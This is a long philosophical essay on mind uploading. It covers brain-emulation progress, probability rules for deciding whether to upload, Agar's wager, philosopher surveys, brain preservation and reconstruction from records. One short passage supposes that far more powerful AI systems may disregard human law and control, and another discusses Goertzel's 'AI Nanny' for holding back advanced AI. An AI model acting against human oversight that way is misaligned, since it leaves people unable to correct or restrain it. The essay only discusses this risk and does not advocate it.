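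Chalmers replied to Plotnitsky that an upload need not be an exact copy. People survive small random changes in their brains all the time, so an approximate match should be enough, but nobody yet knows how much biological detail it requires. This makes it hard to predict when uploading will be possible. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2008 report that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was a little skeptical, and his rough guess for brain emulation was about 2200.

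Researchers have since made progress with small brains. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring to build a simulation that predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar and which ones make it feed. All the model's neurons follow the same simple rule for adding up signals, and the strengths of their connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. The model also leaves out the slower chemical signals that make a hungry fly behave differently from a fed one.

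In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what cells did with how they were connected. In November 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team based the model on data from many animals, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. It also leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's neurons.

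The MICrONS map records one animal's wiring in great detail but covers only a tiny piece of tissue, while the much larger Fugaku simulation doesn't copy any individual's brain. An upload would need that level of detail across a whole human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimeters. Better microscopes and software could close much of this gap, especially since machine learning already does most of the tracing of cells through the images. Even with a complete wiring diagram, researchers would still have to work out how each cell behaves.

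Gradual replacement has the best claim to preserve the person, but it is likely to arrive later than scanning because it needs almost everything scanning needs and much more. Technicians can take years to scan a preserved brain, and they can correct errors in the computer model before anyone runs it. A surgeon who replaces neurons one by one has to work in a living brain. Each device must detect signals that may arrive at thousands of synapses, respond within about a thousandth of a second, and do this for years without overheating or scarring the tissue around it. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain, and it does not replace any of Arbaugh's neurons. Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind but admits that it may not be available in his lifetime.

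AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports a forecast that Musk made in July 2026. Musk has a commercial interest in such predictions, but slower forecasts lead to the same conclusion. Turner and Schneider cite a survey, carried out before today's language models existed, in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human by 2050. Chalmers' estimate for emulating a brain is about 150 years later. He had relied mainly on brain emulation to argue that human-level AI would come at all. If it had come that way, humans would have had the technology for uploading from the start. Instead, companies have built their most capable AI systems by training them on data.

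AI might still make uploading possible sooner. Chalmers hopes that an intelligence explosion would bring extraordinary new technology, and he suggests that people might design the machines to value human enhancement. Humans could then use uploading to catch up after the machines had overtaken them. Until then, humans would live under one of the other options, most likely inferiority, and would depend on the machines to help them out of it.

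The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor to the symposium, thinks humans could rely on contracts and laws to secure the loyalty of machines, as older generations already do with younger ones. Chalmers replies that humans may have too little to offer in exchange, and that much more powerful systems may have no reason to respect human law. He thinks the outcome would depend entirely on what the machines valued.

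People could also try to delay superintelligence until uploading was ready. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would stop anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thinks the idea deserves serious consideration, but he expects a nanny to be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was finished, someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI. Only an enormous worldwide effort might prevent this, and a single rogue project could defeat it. If uploading is a century or more behind AI, the nanny would also have to block more advanced AI for generations.

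## Deciding whether to upload while the philosophy is unsettled

Someone offered the chance to upload may have to decide before philosophers agree about consciousness or survival. They could die while waiting for agreement, so putting off the decision carries a risk too. They can still consider how likely each outcome is and what they would gain or lose.

### A rule for choosing

Uploading works for the person who does it only if the upload is conscious and is that same person. Let c be the chance that the upload is conscious, and s the chance that it is the same person if it is conscious. The chance of both is c × s. Let U be what life as an upload would be worth to the person, and B what the rest of their life would be worth without uploading, on a scale where death counts as zero. Uploading is the better bet if

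c × s × U > B.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.8 and s is 0.5. Their product is 0.4, so life as an upload must be worth more than 2.5 times the alternative. Someone who expects forty more good years should upload only if the new life would be worth more than a hundred such years.

The figures depend on the procedure. A person who finds Dainton or Weber persuasive might set s at 0.9 for gradual uploading and 0.1 for scan-and-copy. With c still at 0.8, uploaded life would have to be worth about 1.4 times the alternative for gradual uploading and 12.5 times for scan-and-copy. A supporter of integrated information theory would set c according to how the machine was built.

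The rule also treats a conscious upload who is someone else as worthless to the person deciding. Followers of Parfit would disagree. If they valued such an upload a fifth as much as their own survival, the 0.4 would rise to 0.48, and uploaded life would need to be worth only about 2.1 times the alternative.

For a dying patient, B is tiny. Gäb imagines a man on the last day of his life. A company offers to scan his brain and run him on its servers for a small fee. With the same chances as before, uploaded life needs to be worth only two and a half days like the one he has left. If the chance of success were one in a thousand, it would need to be worth a thousand such days, which is less than three years. Gäb concludes that the man should probably accept, since he has nothing to lose.

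That is right only if U is positive. U is an average over the ways the upload's life might go, and some of them may be worse than death. The company could run the man for centuries in miserable conditions, with no way for him to end it. If the average is negative, he should refuse however ill he is, and a better chance of surviving the upload makes the offer worse. So a dying patient has less reason than a healthy person to worry about the philosophy, but just as much reason to worry about who will own the server.

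### What philosophers believe

People who cannot judge c and s for themselves might look to expert opinion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers cites, psychological theories of identity were the most popular, and more philosophers thought that a teletransporter's passenger would survive than would die. But among supporters of the further-fact view, 33 percent thought the passenger would survive and 47 percent thought the passenger would die.

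The 2020 survey added a question about uploading. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the roughly one thousand philosophers who answered, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned toward survival, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned toward death, and 18.4 percent gave some other answer.

In the 2020 survey, 35 percent of respondents thought a person would survive the teletransporter and 40 percent thought the person would die. Survival had been the more popular answer in 2009, but the two results are hard to compare because the later survey covered a wider group of philosophers and its percentages leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue. Within the 2020 survey, where comparison is safer, philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, even though psychological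 theories of identity were again the most popular, at 44 percent. Doubts about conscious machines may explain some of the difference. Only 39 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 percent rejected it.

The uploading question doesn't separate the two ways an upload can fail. A philosopher who answered "death" may have thought that the upload would feel nothing or that it would be someone new. The question also doesn't specify whether the emulation replaces the brain slowly or all at once, a difference that Weber and Dainton think determines whether the person survives. The share of philosophers who expect survival is not the probability of survival, because people who lean toward a view may be only slightly more confident in it than in its rival. The survey is still a good reason not to set c × s anywhere near 1.

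### Agar's wager against uploading

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that healthy people should refuse to upload even if they are fairly sure it would work. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. People outside think someone in the room understands them, but nobody does. Searle concludes that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Agar claims only that Searle might be right, and sets out what would follow if he is right and if he is wrong.

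| | The upload is conscious and is you | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact | You live, with the same enhancements |
| Upload | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead |

Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because even a very small chance of heaven, an infinite reward, outweighs any finite loss. Nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so he needs actual probabilities. He imagines someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think, and says that the remaining 20 percent doubt, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

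Under the rule above, a 20 percent risk of failure is not enough by itself to justify refusing to upload. Uploaded life would have to be worth only 1.25 times the alternative, and enthusiasts expect it to be worth much more. Agar therefore has to argue that the gain would be small, and he spends most of his article doing so.

Agar starts with what people would give up by uploading. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that new therapies will eventually add more than a year to people's lives each year, so that people could live for a thousand years in their own bodies. Agar thinks this is easier to achieve than uploading and will probably come first. If so, people who could upload would already be healthy, mildly enhanced and in no hurry to upload.

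Agar also thinks larger enhancements would bring people little extra satisfaction. A one-in-ten chance of a million dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million are both worth $100,000 on average, but most people prefer the first, because a million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people live longer, avoid disease and learn languages easily, and few people have desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy. People who gained such an intellect might even stop caring about what matters to them now. Agar suspects parents would be as horrified to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they will be unable to protect them.

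Agar also speculates that no process may be able to be conscious above a certain speed, since the things our brains do very quickly, such as working out where a tennis ball will land, are mostly unconscious. If so, running an upload faster would make it more intelligent but less likely to feel anything. This is only a guess, and a functionalist has no reason to accept it, but it shows that c and U may not be independent.

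Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that Agar relies on a principle nobody could live by. In an earlier book, Agar had written that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. But crossing the road also carries some risk of death, and so do the brain implants that Agar recommends as a safer alternative, since replacing one part of the brain might end consciousness altogether. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes.

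In his review for the IEET, John Danaher describes another of Levy's objections, that Agar judges the risks and the benefits from different points of view. The risks look large because future people will have a thousand years to lose, while the benefits look small because people today would be delighted with modest enhancements. But someone who has enjoyed those enhancements for centuries may find them ordinary. Levy compares this to a choice between a guaranteed £1 million and a 1 percent chance of £150 million, where most people would take the guaranteed money but a multimillionaire might not.

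According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Agar concedes that a tiny risk would not be enough reason to reject uploading, but argues that the risk is far from tiny. He says that if people who know the same facts and have no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an all-knowing being offering you a bet that pays a small sum if your main philosophical beliefs are true and kills you if they are false. Agar would refuse the bet, even though he is fairly sure that everything is physical.

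Danaher complains that this story only restates the wager. It is also a poor match for uploading because its prize is trivial. Hardly anyone would risk their life for pocket money at any odds, but people might for a thousand years of good life.

The 2020 survey supports Agar better than his own example does. He suspected that philosophers of mind would be hostile to Searle's argument, but 67 percent of the philosophers who answered thought the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese, and 18 percent thought it does. Not all of them were specialists, and someone can agree with Searle about the room while thinking a simulated brain would be conscious. Still, a 20 percent chance that uploads feel nothing does not look too high.

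Agar's table also omits the case in which the upload is conscious but is not you. Adding a 50 percent chance of that raises the value uploaded life must have to justify the risk from 1.25 to 2.5 times that of the alternative, so his case is stronger than he makes it. It still depends on how much people want what uploading offers, and Levy is right that Agar can't settle that for people whose lives will be so different from ours. The wager works best for someone who is healthy, expects to stay healthy for a long time and is content with modest improvements. Agar himself makes an exception for the terminally ill. Danaher points out that the likelihood of life extension coming first doesn't help someone who has to choose before it arrives.

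### Precaution and metaphysical daring

Schneider would also refuse. Schneider and Mandik describe a precautionary stance on which people should not replace brain tissue with silicon unless someone has confirmed that consciousness survives the change. This is sensible advice about a new drug, because doctors can test it. But if no test can distinguish a conscious upload from one that only behaves as if it were conscious, the advice amounts to never uploading. A dying patient who followed it would turn down even a very good chance of survival.

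Her co-author Mandik describes the opposite attitude in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy* (2015). He finds the arguments for and against surviving an upload equally convincing and suspects the debate is at a stalemate. He calls people who upload anyway "metaphysically daring". They risk an avoidable harm for a gain they could not otherwise get, without knowing which will follow.

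The less a copy has in common with the original, the more daring it is to bet that they are the same person. Stepping into a teletransporter takes some daring. Relying on a simulation of the whole body takes more, and relying on one that covers only the brain and ignores everything smaller than a neuron takes more still. The most daring bet is to expect to survive as a program built from one's social media posts.

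Mandik then compares two people. Mary believes that she can survive through digital backups, so she makes many and stores them in different places. Bob believes that a backup would not be him, so he makes none. When an accident destroys Mary's body, someone starts one of her backups, which makes more backups because it behaves as Mary did. When an accident destroys Bob's body, there is no backup to start. Over time, the world fills with beings who act on Mary's belief, whether or not it is true. Mandik speaks of "quasi-beliefs", states that have the same effects on behavior as beliefs, to avoid assuming that the backups really believe anything.

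The same process favors people who think that survival requires very little information, because more copies of them would fit in the same storage and they would spread faster. Mandik cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that a human brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt thinks that a file of about 8 × 10¹² bits, recording someone's mannerisms, memories, feelings and beliefs, would be enough. A store of 10¹⁸ bits would hold 1,000 copies of someone who accepted Moravec's figure as the requirement for survival, but 125,000 copies of someone who accepted Rothblatt's.

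Mandik's account of how the belief would spread is convincing, but it gives no reason to think the belief is true. In his example, the scan destroys the brain, so if Bob is right, Mary died at the first upload and the thousands of backups don't help her. Mandik suggests she might value the backups as people value their descendants, their work or the success of a team. Those are reasonable things to value, but someone who uploads for that kind of reason is leaving a legacy, which they could usually do without destroying their brain.

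Schneider and Mandik agree that a pluralistic society should respect both people who are cautious about uploading and people who are willing to risk it, and should not expect science alone to decide between them. Nobody should therefore have to upload to keep a job or see a doctor, and companies selling the procedure should not advertise it as a proven way to survive.

### Whether social acceptance would be evidence

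Chalmers expects most people to accept uploading once their own friends and relatives have done it. He says that doubting whether uploads are conscious will come to seem like suspecting that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies, and believing that gradual uploading kills people will seem faintly ridiculous.

He may well be right about what people will think, but an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Uploaded friends would seem the same whether they had survived, lost all experience or been replaced by someone new, so people's acceptance would not help show which had happened.

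People could still learn from meeting uploads whether the engineering works. Suppose, before anyone uploads, you think there is a 70 percent chance that engineers can build an emulation that works as a brain does, and an 80 percent chance that such an emulation would be conscious. If you assume that a failed emulation would not be conscious, the overall chance that an upload would be conscious is 56 percent. Years of dealing with normal-seeming uploads could convince you that the engineering works, which would raise the figure to 80 percent. Meeting more uploads could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether a working emulation is conscious.

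The comparison with ethnicity and gender is also weak. People of every ethnicity and gender have the same kind of brain, so no serious theory of consciousness gives a reason to doubt that they are conscious, whereas biological theories do give a reason to doubt that a silicon brain is.

Mandik's argument makes acceptance of uploading even less informative. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which 900 refuse to upload and 100 each replace themselves with 100 running copies. The town now has 10,000 uploads and 900 biological people, so about 92 percent of its residents accept uploading, even though nobody has changed their mind.

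Surveys suggest that present attitudes also have little to do with the arguments. In *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Kaj_Sotala (2018) quotes research with 952 participants in which people who valued purity and were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn uploading, while people who were anxious about death were more accepting. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports a survey of 1,007 people in which those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered were the least likely to approve. Both projects measured moral approval, not beliefs about survival. But if fear of death makes people more favorable to uploading, a society could come to accept it because people badly want it to work.

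### Preserving a brain for later

Nobody can upload yet, but people with enough money or the right insurance can already arrange for a company to preserve their brains at a very low temperature after death. Chalmers points out that views about uploading therefore affect near-term decisions, since customers can leave instructions for what to do as technology improves.

The first uncertainty is whether a preserved brain still contains the person's memories. In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists related questions. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on how neurons connect and how strong the connections are, the kind of structure that preservation is meant to keep. The median estimate was about a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory create a working emulation from a preserved brain. A customer's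 chances may be worse because, as Chalmers notes, much information may be lost in death itself.

The decision rule applies here with two more probabilities. Suppose the brain has a 0.4 chance of keeping enough information, there is a 0.1 chance that anyone will ever upload it, and c × s is 0.4 as before. The first figure comes from a survey, and the others are illustrations. Multiplied together, they give 0.016, or about one chance in sixty. If life as an upload would be worth a hundred good years, preservation is worth about 1.6 good years on average. Customers give up no years of life, since they will already have died, but they spend money that they or their families could have used.

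Customers also have to say whether they want their brain revived or uploaded. Chalmers thinks it natural to regard a revived brain as a person waking from a long coma, who might then choose to upload gradually. On the strict version of Dainton's theory, however, the person has already died, because a frozen brain has lost its capacity for experience. Revival still avoids both the change of material and the move to a new machine, so a customer who is unsure about uploading has good reason to prefer it.

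The choice matters because the most likely method of scanning a frozen brain cuts it into slices. Someone who thinks that copying is death should forbid this, even if that delays revival by centuries. Someone confident of surviving a scan might ask for it as soon as it works, because the storage company could fail during a longer wait. Someone unsure could reasonably allow only scans that leave the brain intact, unless the brain would otherwise be lost.

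Some people have few doubts about uploading. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves now. The survey's author found this baffling, and asked whether they would really accept a 1 percent chance of dying today as readily as a 1 percent chance of the simulated person dying in 200 years. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* defends an attitude of this kind by arguing, as Parfit does, that psychological continuity matters and identity does not.

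### Reconstruction from records

Most people will not have their brains preserved, and some will die in ways that make preservation impossible. Their remaining hope is that a superintelligent system will rebuild their minds from whatever records survive.

How much hope reconstruction offers depends on views about other kinds of uploading. Chalmers says that a pessimist will regard a reconstructed Einstein as at best a copy, while an optimist will think that Einstein has woken from a long coma. A closest-continuer theorist can agree with the optimist, because the original Einstein is no longer alive to be a closer continuer.

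But even someone optimistic about scanning has reason to be less optimistic about reconstruction from letters and videos. A good scan would record memories that the person never mentioned to anyone. A system working only from letters and videos would have to guess at those memories, and two systems could produce two different people who both fitted the records perfectly. If survival depends on memory, each of them would have only some of the memories that survival requires.

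Keeping records takes little effort, so even a slight chance of being reconstructed from them may justify it. Getting anyone to use them is harder. Billions of people have lived, and Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to bring them all back. He considers leaving money to grow with compound interest and pay for the work, but points out that money may be worthless after an intelligence explosion. His own strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".
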